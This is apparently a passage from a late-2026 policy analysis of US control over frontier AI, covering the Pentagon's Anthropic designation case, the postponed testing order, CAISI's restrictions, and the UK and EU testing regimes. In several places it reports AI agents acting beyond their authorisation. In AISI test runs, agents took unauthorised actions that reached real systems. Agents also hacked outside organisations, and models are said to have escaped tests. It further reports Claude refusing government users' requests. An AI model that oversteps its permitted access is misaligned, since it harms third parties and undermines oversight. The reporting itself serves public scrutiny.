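The exclusion under section 4713 stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it in June, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

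Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied heavily on the words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted that as manipulating the product's design. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court rejected Anthropic's argument that the law requires a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision, since section 3252, unlike section 4713, requires an adversary.

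The judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might not perform when needed. They cited Claude's refusals of requests from government users and a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Lin had examined what appear to be the same events and thought them minor. The refusals she discussed affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve them. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

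By this stage the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. That is true of every AI developer, but Anthropic differed in having told the Pentagon that it did not want Claude to do certain lawful tasks.

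On free speech, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it held that the department had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it received the formal determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

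The two courts can differ on the statutes without contradicting each other, but their findings on motive are harder to reconcile because Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute. The findings may differ partly because Lin was also judging the two posts, which went far beyond the Pentagon's supply chain and contained the most openly political language. A narrow exclusion looks more like a procurement decision when a court considers it separately.

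### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

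The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent also helps Anthropic.

Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. Other agencies can use Claude because the September ruling concerns only the Pentagon and Lin's ruling removed the wider ban.

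### Using a supplier labelled a risk

While the Pentagon was defending the designation, other officials were working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin cited April news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to follow. NASA could use Mythos because Lin had blocked the government-wide ban in March. But the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which had excluded Anthropic under a law that was still in force. The 180-day removal period allowed a gradual phase-out of old products, but it does not obviously explain why the NSA would start using a new one.

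The government explained that it saw Mythos as a "separate national security moment". On this view, finding and repairing flaws before an enemy exploits them is a different problem from deciding how the military may use Claude in operations.

Whether this is convincing depends on which risk officials had in mind. If they feared that Claude would refuse an order in combat, they could consistently use Mythos to search for flaws, where a refusal would cause some delay and they could turn to another tool. The danger the D.C. Circuit accepted was close to this fear of refusal in combat. But Michael's memo described a "hostile party" whose products might contain hidden backdoors. An agency that believed this would be reckless to let the company's model examine its networks, unless it isolated the model very carefully. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would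 collaborate with a company it considered so dangerous.

The threat to use the Defense Production Act has a similar problem. It makes little sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military, even though a government may want to compel the supply of a product because it is both essential and unreliable.

### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that military decisions should rest with officials accountable to voters, who can remove a president for misusing autonomous weapons but have no such power over Amodei. If each supplier kept a list of lawful operations it disapproved of, commanders would have to plan around several private policies that might change. AI makes this worse because training can build a developer's values into the product, and a customer may not notice them until the model refuses a request. Even if the Pentagon stopped buying Claude,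 it would remain in software that other contractors supply.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) made a version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business" but objected to a vendor staying essential to military work while reserving control over lawful uses.

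Anthropic can answer that it offered to leave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told the company that many others had no such objections, so the military could have gotten its clause from one of them. According to Lin, existing procurement rules could have addressed even the worry about subcontractors. Lin also noted that Michael never raised the issue in his memo. Besides securing a reliable supplier, a designation that frightens civilian customers gives every other developer reason to fear being penalized for a public refusal.

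The Pentagon has a stronger case than Anthropic on what it may demand, but a weaker one on how it responded when Anthropic refused. The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens Anthropic's legal case against that response, but it does not provide a security reason for cutting off Claude at agencies with no combat role.

### How far a buyer's displeasure travels

Agencies with no part in the dispute acted on Trump's post almost at once. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform. The federal personnel office blocked Claude, and the Treasury, the health department and a housing finance regulator ended access to it or began to. State Department staff received a message to cancel everything with Anthropic "[p]er POTUS". The records Lin quotes refer to the president's instruction, not to any agency's own tests of Claude. This is direct evidence that a quarrel between one buyer and one supplier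 changed access decisions across the government.

The evidence is much thinner for the April objection to wider Mythos access and the June export order. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have been quicker to act, but officials outside the Pentagon made both decisions and gave reasons specific to Mythos and Fable. Lin had emails and internal notices, while accounts of the April and June decisions rely largely on unnamed officials. Her finding of retaliation covers only the February and March measures, and the D.C. Circuit disagreed with her about motive in the part of the dispute it reviewed.

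The conflict between the Pentagon's roles as buyer and reviewer of AI models will outlast this case. Since June the director of the NSA, an agency inside the Pentagon, has decided which models fall under the voluntary review before release. A developer negotiating a contract with the Pentagon may therefore have an unreleased model under assessment elsewhere in the same department. Even if no official makes a threat, the developer may remember what happened to Anthropic. Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, reported that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If contractors keep quiet, outsiders will be less able to learn when a buyer's demands have influenced what a company releases.

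## How agencies, advisers and executives influence decisions

Officials and companies can influence access decisions without arguing about any particular model. They can try to determine which agency leads the testing, what an executive order says, whether the public sees the results, and who speaks to the president before a decision. In 2026, people in and around the Trump administration competed over all four.

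### Agencies competing to lead

The agency that leads the testing chooses the tests, sees the results first and has a large say in what stays secret. In May 2026 the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were competing to lead it. One person called the dispute a "knife fight", Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*.

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. The next day CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, announced its three new testing agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the department had deleted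 the announcement from its website within a week. The department gave no explanation, and CAISI continued testing. The timing is consistent with a struggle over who should speak for the government on testing, but it doesn't prove that such a struggle caused the deletion.

The intelligence agencies and Commerce each had a reasonable case. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced cyber skills. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that intelligence agencies had previously needed "a lot of hand holding" from the companies but now felt ready to test models themselves. Commerce had working relationships with developers and a staff that Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency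 we need* ranked among the strongest technical teams in Washington. It had also published results, which intelligence agencies seldom do.

The Treasury's prominence is harder to explain, because CISA and NIST normally lead on software flaws. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* quoted a technology industry source who asked what "substantive expertise" the Treasury had. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos, partly because of the danger to banks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quoted a source who said the private sector and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent as "a sober actor". That trust is a good reason to consult Bessent, but a weaker reason to put a finance ministry in charge of a software clearinghouse, which will outlast any one secretary.

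By mid-June Bessent was also at odds with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and allies in the White House thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together.

Personal standing was also at stake. Sources told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been out of favour until the export order against Anthropic. Afterwards, a senior official said of him, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." If forceful action wins officials influence, they have an incentive to use formal powers when a conversation might be enough. There is no evidence that this was Lutnick's motive.

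### The order that Trump postponed in May

Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the text of the executive order on frontier models and briefed leading AI companies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported the voluntary testing. David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI and crypto czar in late March, still attended official briefings and reportedly said he would not oppose the plan.

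On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that Sacks had called President Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", and "derailed it".

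Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios. Kahn described the calls as a joint campaign, which reportedly included trying to get Vice President JD Vance's staff to raise concerns with Trump.

Musk denied pressing for the delay, writing on X that he still didn't know what was in the order and that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Trump Puts Planned AI Order on Hold* (2026). His account and Axios's can both be true if Trump decided early on Thursday and spoke to Musk later that morning. Meta did not immediately comment, and none of these reports quotes what Zuckerberg said. The evidence of influence is fairly good for Sacks, weak for Zuckerberg and contested for Musk.

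#### Reasons for the delay

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, without naming them, and that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. One source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "something doomers wanted", meaning people who fear catastrophe from AI. If that is right, Sacks had little persuading to do, and the call mattered mainly because it reached Trump before the ceremony.

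According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks argued that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The draft already included a clause stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but the clause could not bind a future president, so it did not fully address Sacks's objections.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was about as mild as a serious response could be. They accepted that 90 days was a real burden and that helping to choose trusted partners let officials favor some companies over others. But they argued that without an order, officials would still get models through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless".

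Events in June gave both arguments some support. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 as if the release required permission, much as Sacks had feared. But the harshest measure of the month, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, relied on export powers that Commerce would have had even without the order.

The callers had commercial interests. Meta and xAI were both building advanced models, and a long review could delay their products. Sacks is a technology investor. But xAI had agreed two weeks earlier to let CAISI test its models before release, so it did not object to all such testing. The order's corporate supporters had interests too. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with government testers since 2024, so they may have found the review easier to handle than a newcomer would.

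#### Supporters of the order

Bessent belonged to a White House faction that took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted Trump to sign the draft. Outside the government, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists sent the president an open letter days before the planned signing ceremony. They asked for compulsory testing and approval of powerful models, which went well beyond the draft. Humans First, a conservative group suspicious of the technology industry, organised the letter.

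White House officials had not agreed on how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, publicly criticized the idea, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". So the draft that Sacks attacked was already a compromise, closer to Wiles's position than to Bannon's.

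### From the May draft to the signed order

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes its text as "nearly identical" to a draft Politico published on 22 May. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences, shown in the first two rows of the table.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
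|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Consultation with Commerce | The NIST director | The commerce secretary, through the NIST director |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Unchanged |
| Clause on mandatory licensing | States that the section does not authorise it | Unchanged |

Washington Technology contradicted BGR's account of the Commerce change, reporting that the reference to NIST was the addition. CyberScoop reported that the draft already gave NIST a role in defining which models to cover, which supports BGR's account.

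Some industry officials had wanted a review of only 14 days, so the 30-day review was a compromise. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vance's counsel, called the change a "minor win" for the industry. Cooksey correctly noted that Trump then signed practically the same text, and concluded that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

A window two months shorter can still matter a great deal to a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks. For testers, the effect depends on the kind of test. In 30 days, a prepared team can do many runs on an existing simulated network such as AISI's Zero Energy, but neither window is long enough to build a similar network for a particular model.

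The shorter window also reduces how many reviews overlap. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who counted six model releases in one three-month period. At that rate, if every model qualified and the government used the full window, about six models would be under review at once with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. The government would review the same number of models per month but have a third of the time for each.

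Adding the commerce secretary to the consultation gave Lutnick a formal role, but no control over the benchmark or the designation of models. Ten days later he had a far greater effect by using export controls, a power outside the order.

### Control over CAISI and its results

Unnamed sources told Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal that administration officials, including Cairncross, had instructed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the June order. The sources linked the instruction to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Ramkumar's 9 June article, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, is the original source for many later accounts of the restrictions on CAISI.

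According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, CAISI was to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Her reply neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

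Under the instruction, the government kept the same evidence, but the people who had produced it no longer decided whether to publish it. Officials had a reason to review reports before publication, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a system could help criminals. But CAISI's public reports consist largely of scores and comparisons, so it is less clear why all of them had to be delayed.

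Politicians from both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June, asking them to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's published findings on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick to justify the restriction. He also cited reports that CAISI had dropped propaganda and censorship from its published evaluations of Chinese models, although Trump had told it in his AI Action Plan to study both and to publish as appropriate.

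Despite the halt, CAISI published a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 in July. But Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Officials may have allowed some reports in the summer and blocked later ones. If they favoured reports on foreign models, readers would learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones.

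#### Changes of leadership

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI in April after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had "ousted" both, but the Commerce Department told Axios that Fall had resigned. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

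In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that a White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce, while a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If the Commerce official's account is correct, the White House already shared control of CAISI when Cairncross and others told the centre to stop publishing.

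Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with a September order for agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Critics worried that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

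Neither report describes White House staff changing a finding. But the arrangement makes such a change easier to hide, because an official who supervises the testers can ask for a revision before anyone else sees the draft. If CAISI published its own results, an official who wanted a different conclusion would have to dispute them openly.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a few days after technology companies signed the White House accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay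 Clayton* (2026) also lists Vance and Bessent. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) describes Clayton as a corporate lawyer who helped set up a cybersecurity practice and led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". This view about competition with other countries could influence a report that also has to weigh the case for caution.

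In these accounts, the force has no reported power to test models, set the classified threshold or require a licence. It matters because its members will select and interpret evidence for the president.

The intelligence side gained the most from this. The June order gives the director of national intelligence no named role, but Clayton now coordinates AI policy across the government. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* noted that intelligence agencies had already sought a bigger role in evaluating models. The named members include Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic, but nobody from the Commerce Department.

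Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael framed model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. But Ferguson's agency protects consumers, and Trump said the force would consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. If the White House publishes the report, it should be easier to judge how much weight their views get.

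In addition to Clayton's report, Trump has commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks, who helped to stop the May signing by telephone, now sits on that council, which also gives him a formal way to advise in writing.

### Reaching the president through other officials

Companies can influence decisions without speaking to Trump directly. In June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the company's finding about Fable to Bessent, although the Treasury does not oversee AI testing. If Jassy had sent the finding to CAISI instead, staff there could have reproduced it. Bessent could not test it, but he could quickly take it to the president's closest staff.

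Transformer described the export order as the outcome of a "war of influence" among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick, whose department issued the order. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but the testing appears to have had little effect on the decision.

The same informal channels helped Anthropic. In April Wiles listened to Bessent's concerns about Mythos and the financial system, which helped reopen talks with the company. After the June shutdown, Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms closer to those Sacks wanted. A company may therefore lose a model and get it back through conversations among the same few people, and the outcome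 may depend on who remains in office. Sriram Krishnan, another technology investor who had helped shape AI policy, planned to leave the White House by the end of June. Cairncross's head of policy also planned to leave, at an unspecified date.

### Five checks for improper influence

The following checks help to tell legitimate influence from the kind that overrides the evidence or favours one company:

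- **A standard fixed beforehand.** Officials who choose the standard after seeing the results can fit it to the company they want to restrict or spare.
- **Evidence that preceded the decision.** An analysis written afterwards may only justify what officials had already decided.
- **Like treatment of comparable models.** If two models pose similar risks, officials should be able to explain any difference in terms.
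- **A chance to reply.** The people affected may know that a claim is wrong or have a less damaging solution.
- **Disclosure of private contacts.** Outsiders cannot judge a caller's interests if they don't know about the call.

The table applies these checks to three decisions from 2026. The rule postponed in May was for all developers rather than one model, so the check on like treatment covers only whether the delay formally favoured some developers.

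| Check | April objection to more Mythos users | May postponement | June export order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed beforehand | None published | None published | None published |
| Evidence came first | Partly: British tests existed, but their role is unknown | Unknown: Trump cited China but no analysis | Partly: Amazon's finding came first, but official tests are unpublished |
| Like treatment | Doubtful: GPT-5.5 got less scrutiny | Yes: the delay applied to all developers | Doubtful: OpenAI later got a request, not an order |
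| Chance to reply | Probably: officials later approved a longer list | Apparently not for the order's supporters | Disputed: hours of talks or a 90-minute deadline |
| Contacts disclosed | Unknown whether outsiders were involved | No: most details came from leaks | No: officials would not confirm Jassy's part |

The April result on like treatment is the most suggestive, because comparing how the government treated two similar models could reveal favouritism. GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and AISI, but according to Kahn, the government did not examine the expansion of OpenAI's trusted-access programme as closely. However, Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos at the time, and the two models were not equal in CAISI's ExploitBench results. Officials may have had a security reason for the difference in scrutiny, but they have not published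 one.

The lack of a standard was also easier to excuse in April than in June. Mythos surprised the government, which could not have written a rule for a danger it had not yet noticed. By 12 June, officials had had two months to agree on at least a provisional test for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model.

A decision can fail several checks and still be right. If a model were about to help criminals attack hospitals, officials would be justified in acting first and hearing the company's case afterwards. The checks identify decisions that need an explanation, and they are most useful when officials can give one, even if only to Congress in private.

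#### Arguments against strict checks

Defenders of the president can argue that elected officials should not need permission from testers. Trump's administration openly dismissed AI safety rules when it took office, so he hardly betrayed his voters by delaying an order he considered burdensome. That is a strong defence of his right to decide, but voters can hold a president to account only for what they know about, and the public learned of Sacks's call because officials talked to reporters. It is also uncertain whether Trump was following his supporters' wishes. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% wanted the government to test models for safety before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones.

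Another argument is that excluding executives would make decisions worse, because they know things officials do not. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable's safeguards, and developers know how long a review would delay a launch. But executives' expertise helps only if they know what they are discussing, and Musk said he had not known what was in the May order. A president who hears from several companies can also more easily notice self-interest than one who hears from a few callers. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) listed the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" among the reasons to doubt that it could oversee AI risks.

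Officials must also keep some evidence secret, such as an unpatched flaw, an intelligence source or the questions in a classified test. This limits how fully they can satisfy the checks on standards and evidence. Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold records of private contacts, because disclosing that Sacks telephoned the president about a draft order on 21 May would not help an attacker.

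## How Britain, the European Union and others divide testing from decisions

In Washington, a few officials can influence who tests a model, who may use it and what the public learns about the test results. Britain assigns testing to a body with no say over releases. In the European Union, one institution handles both testing and enforcement, but the law sets the procedure it must follow. The table shows these arrangements as of early December 2026.

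| | Who tests | Is access voluntary? | Who can restrict a model | What review exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI and the NSA | Formally, yes | Commerce, through export controls; the Pentagon, for its own supply chain | Courts for formal orders, little for requests |
| Britain | AISI | Yes | Nobody has a specific power | Questions from Parliament |
| European Union | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | No, once the Commission demands access | The European Commission | EU courts |
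| Germany | A new institute, still being built | Yes | Not the institute | EU courts for Commission decisions |
| China | The provider, checked by regulators | No, for many public services | The internet regulator | Formal appeals, but no independent courts |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government created AISI within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to a minister. In February 2025 the technology secretary renamed the institute and narrowed its focus without changing any law. AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computers. Its budget is many times CAISI's reported $10 million.

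Developers voluntarily let AISI test models before launch, and this has often worked well. In May 2026, AISI was the only European authority to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model, while the European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company about it without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Companies gain expert testing and risk little, because AISI cannot delay a launch.

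AISI regularly publishes scores for named American models, as it did in December with the Zero Energy test. It has also disclosed its own failures. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that during 122 test runs in late July, AI agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, and some reached real systems. AISI found no resulting harm. But no law requires AISI to publish, and a minister would find it easier to stop a report than if AISI were independent.

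The weakness of voluntary access became clear in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* noted that the news broke the same week Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations arguing for AISI to play a leading role in AI safety. Burnham's government played down the effect. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already written to a parliamentary committee about the institute's lack of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

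The interruption was short. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not yet on sale, confirming that it again had early access to the company's models. But British ministers could not have compelled either company to hand over a model during the interruption.

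#### Plans to change the law

Narayan had defended voluntary testing in August without ruling out a legal duty. In September the government rejected the idea of an emergency power to switch off AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The October plans included possible amendments to a cybersecurity bill, mainly on reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The institute had called in July for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

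A House of Commons committee has since proposed a similar arrangement, which the Society for Computers and Law describes in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release.

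The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Until Parliament passes one, AISI makes no release decision that a developer could challenge in court. Outside scrutiny comes mostly from MPs, who can question de Zoete and the responsible ministers but cannot order a company to do anything about a model.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models", a category that includes frontier models. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyber-attacks, help with weapons, and loss of human control. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises them.

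The Commission first asks a developer for documents and information. If these are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. The Office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, but it must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline.

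Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, limit sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimated that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same 3% ceiling for every breach, including refusing information or access, for which Christoph gave a ceiling of 1%.

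The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". To request a model's withdrawal, it has to meet only the general condition that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this wording could leave room for political influence by letting the Commission request a withdrawal without having tested the model, though such a request would be harder to defend in court.

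Developers can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make these legally binding. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June were not legally binding in this way.

#### When the powers began

The developers' duties started on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. In between, a law known as the Digital Omnibus amended the Act. It kept the date for general-purpose models but postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), those rules now apply from December 2027 for systems such as AI used in recruitment, and from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

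#### The route to court

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The developer can challenge a fine in court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, confirms that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can change the amount. It would normally uphold or annul other decisions.

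A company would usually challenge a decision first in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, within two months. Suing does not automatically suspend the decision, but judges can suspend it in urgent cases. For a product that competitors may overtake in a few weeks, a ruling on temporary suspension could matter more than the final judgment.

#### How the Commission has used them

The Commission took the first step in August, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents some of the companies concerned, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and independent testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had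 not published summaries of their training data.

In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's rules for models apply to those a company places on the EU market, and a model that escapes during development may not be on any market yet. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission had by late November asked both companies for more detail on the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes made since. An open letter described in the same newsletter urged the EU to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. By then there was no public sign that the Commission had forced a developer to open a model to testing,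 restricted a model or fined anyone.

This caution is partly deliberate. The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice and reserves its formal powers for when they fall short. The Commission also has few testers. Shortly before enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit, about a third the size of AISI's technical staff.

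The Commission also faces political pressure. Its commissioners enforce the Act but also negotiate with Washington on trade and technology. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million competition fine against Google, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Campaigners, meanwhile, pressed the Commission to use its new AI powers early. The Commission also wants the models for Europe's own cyber defence, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with companies it may have to punish.

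### Germany and China

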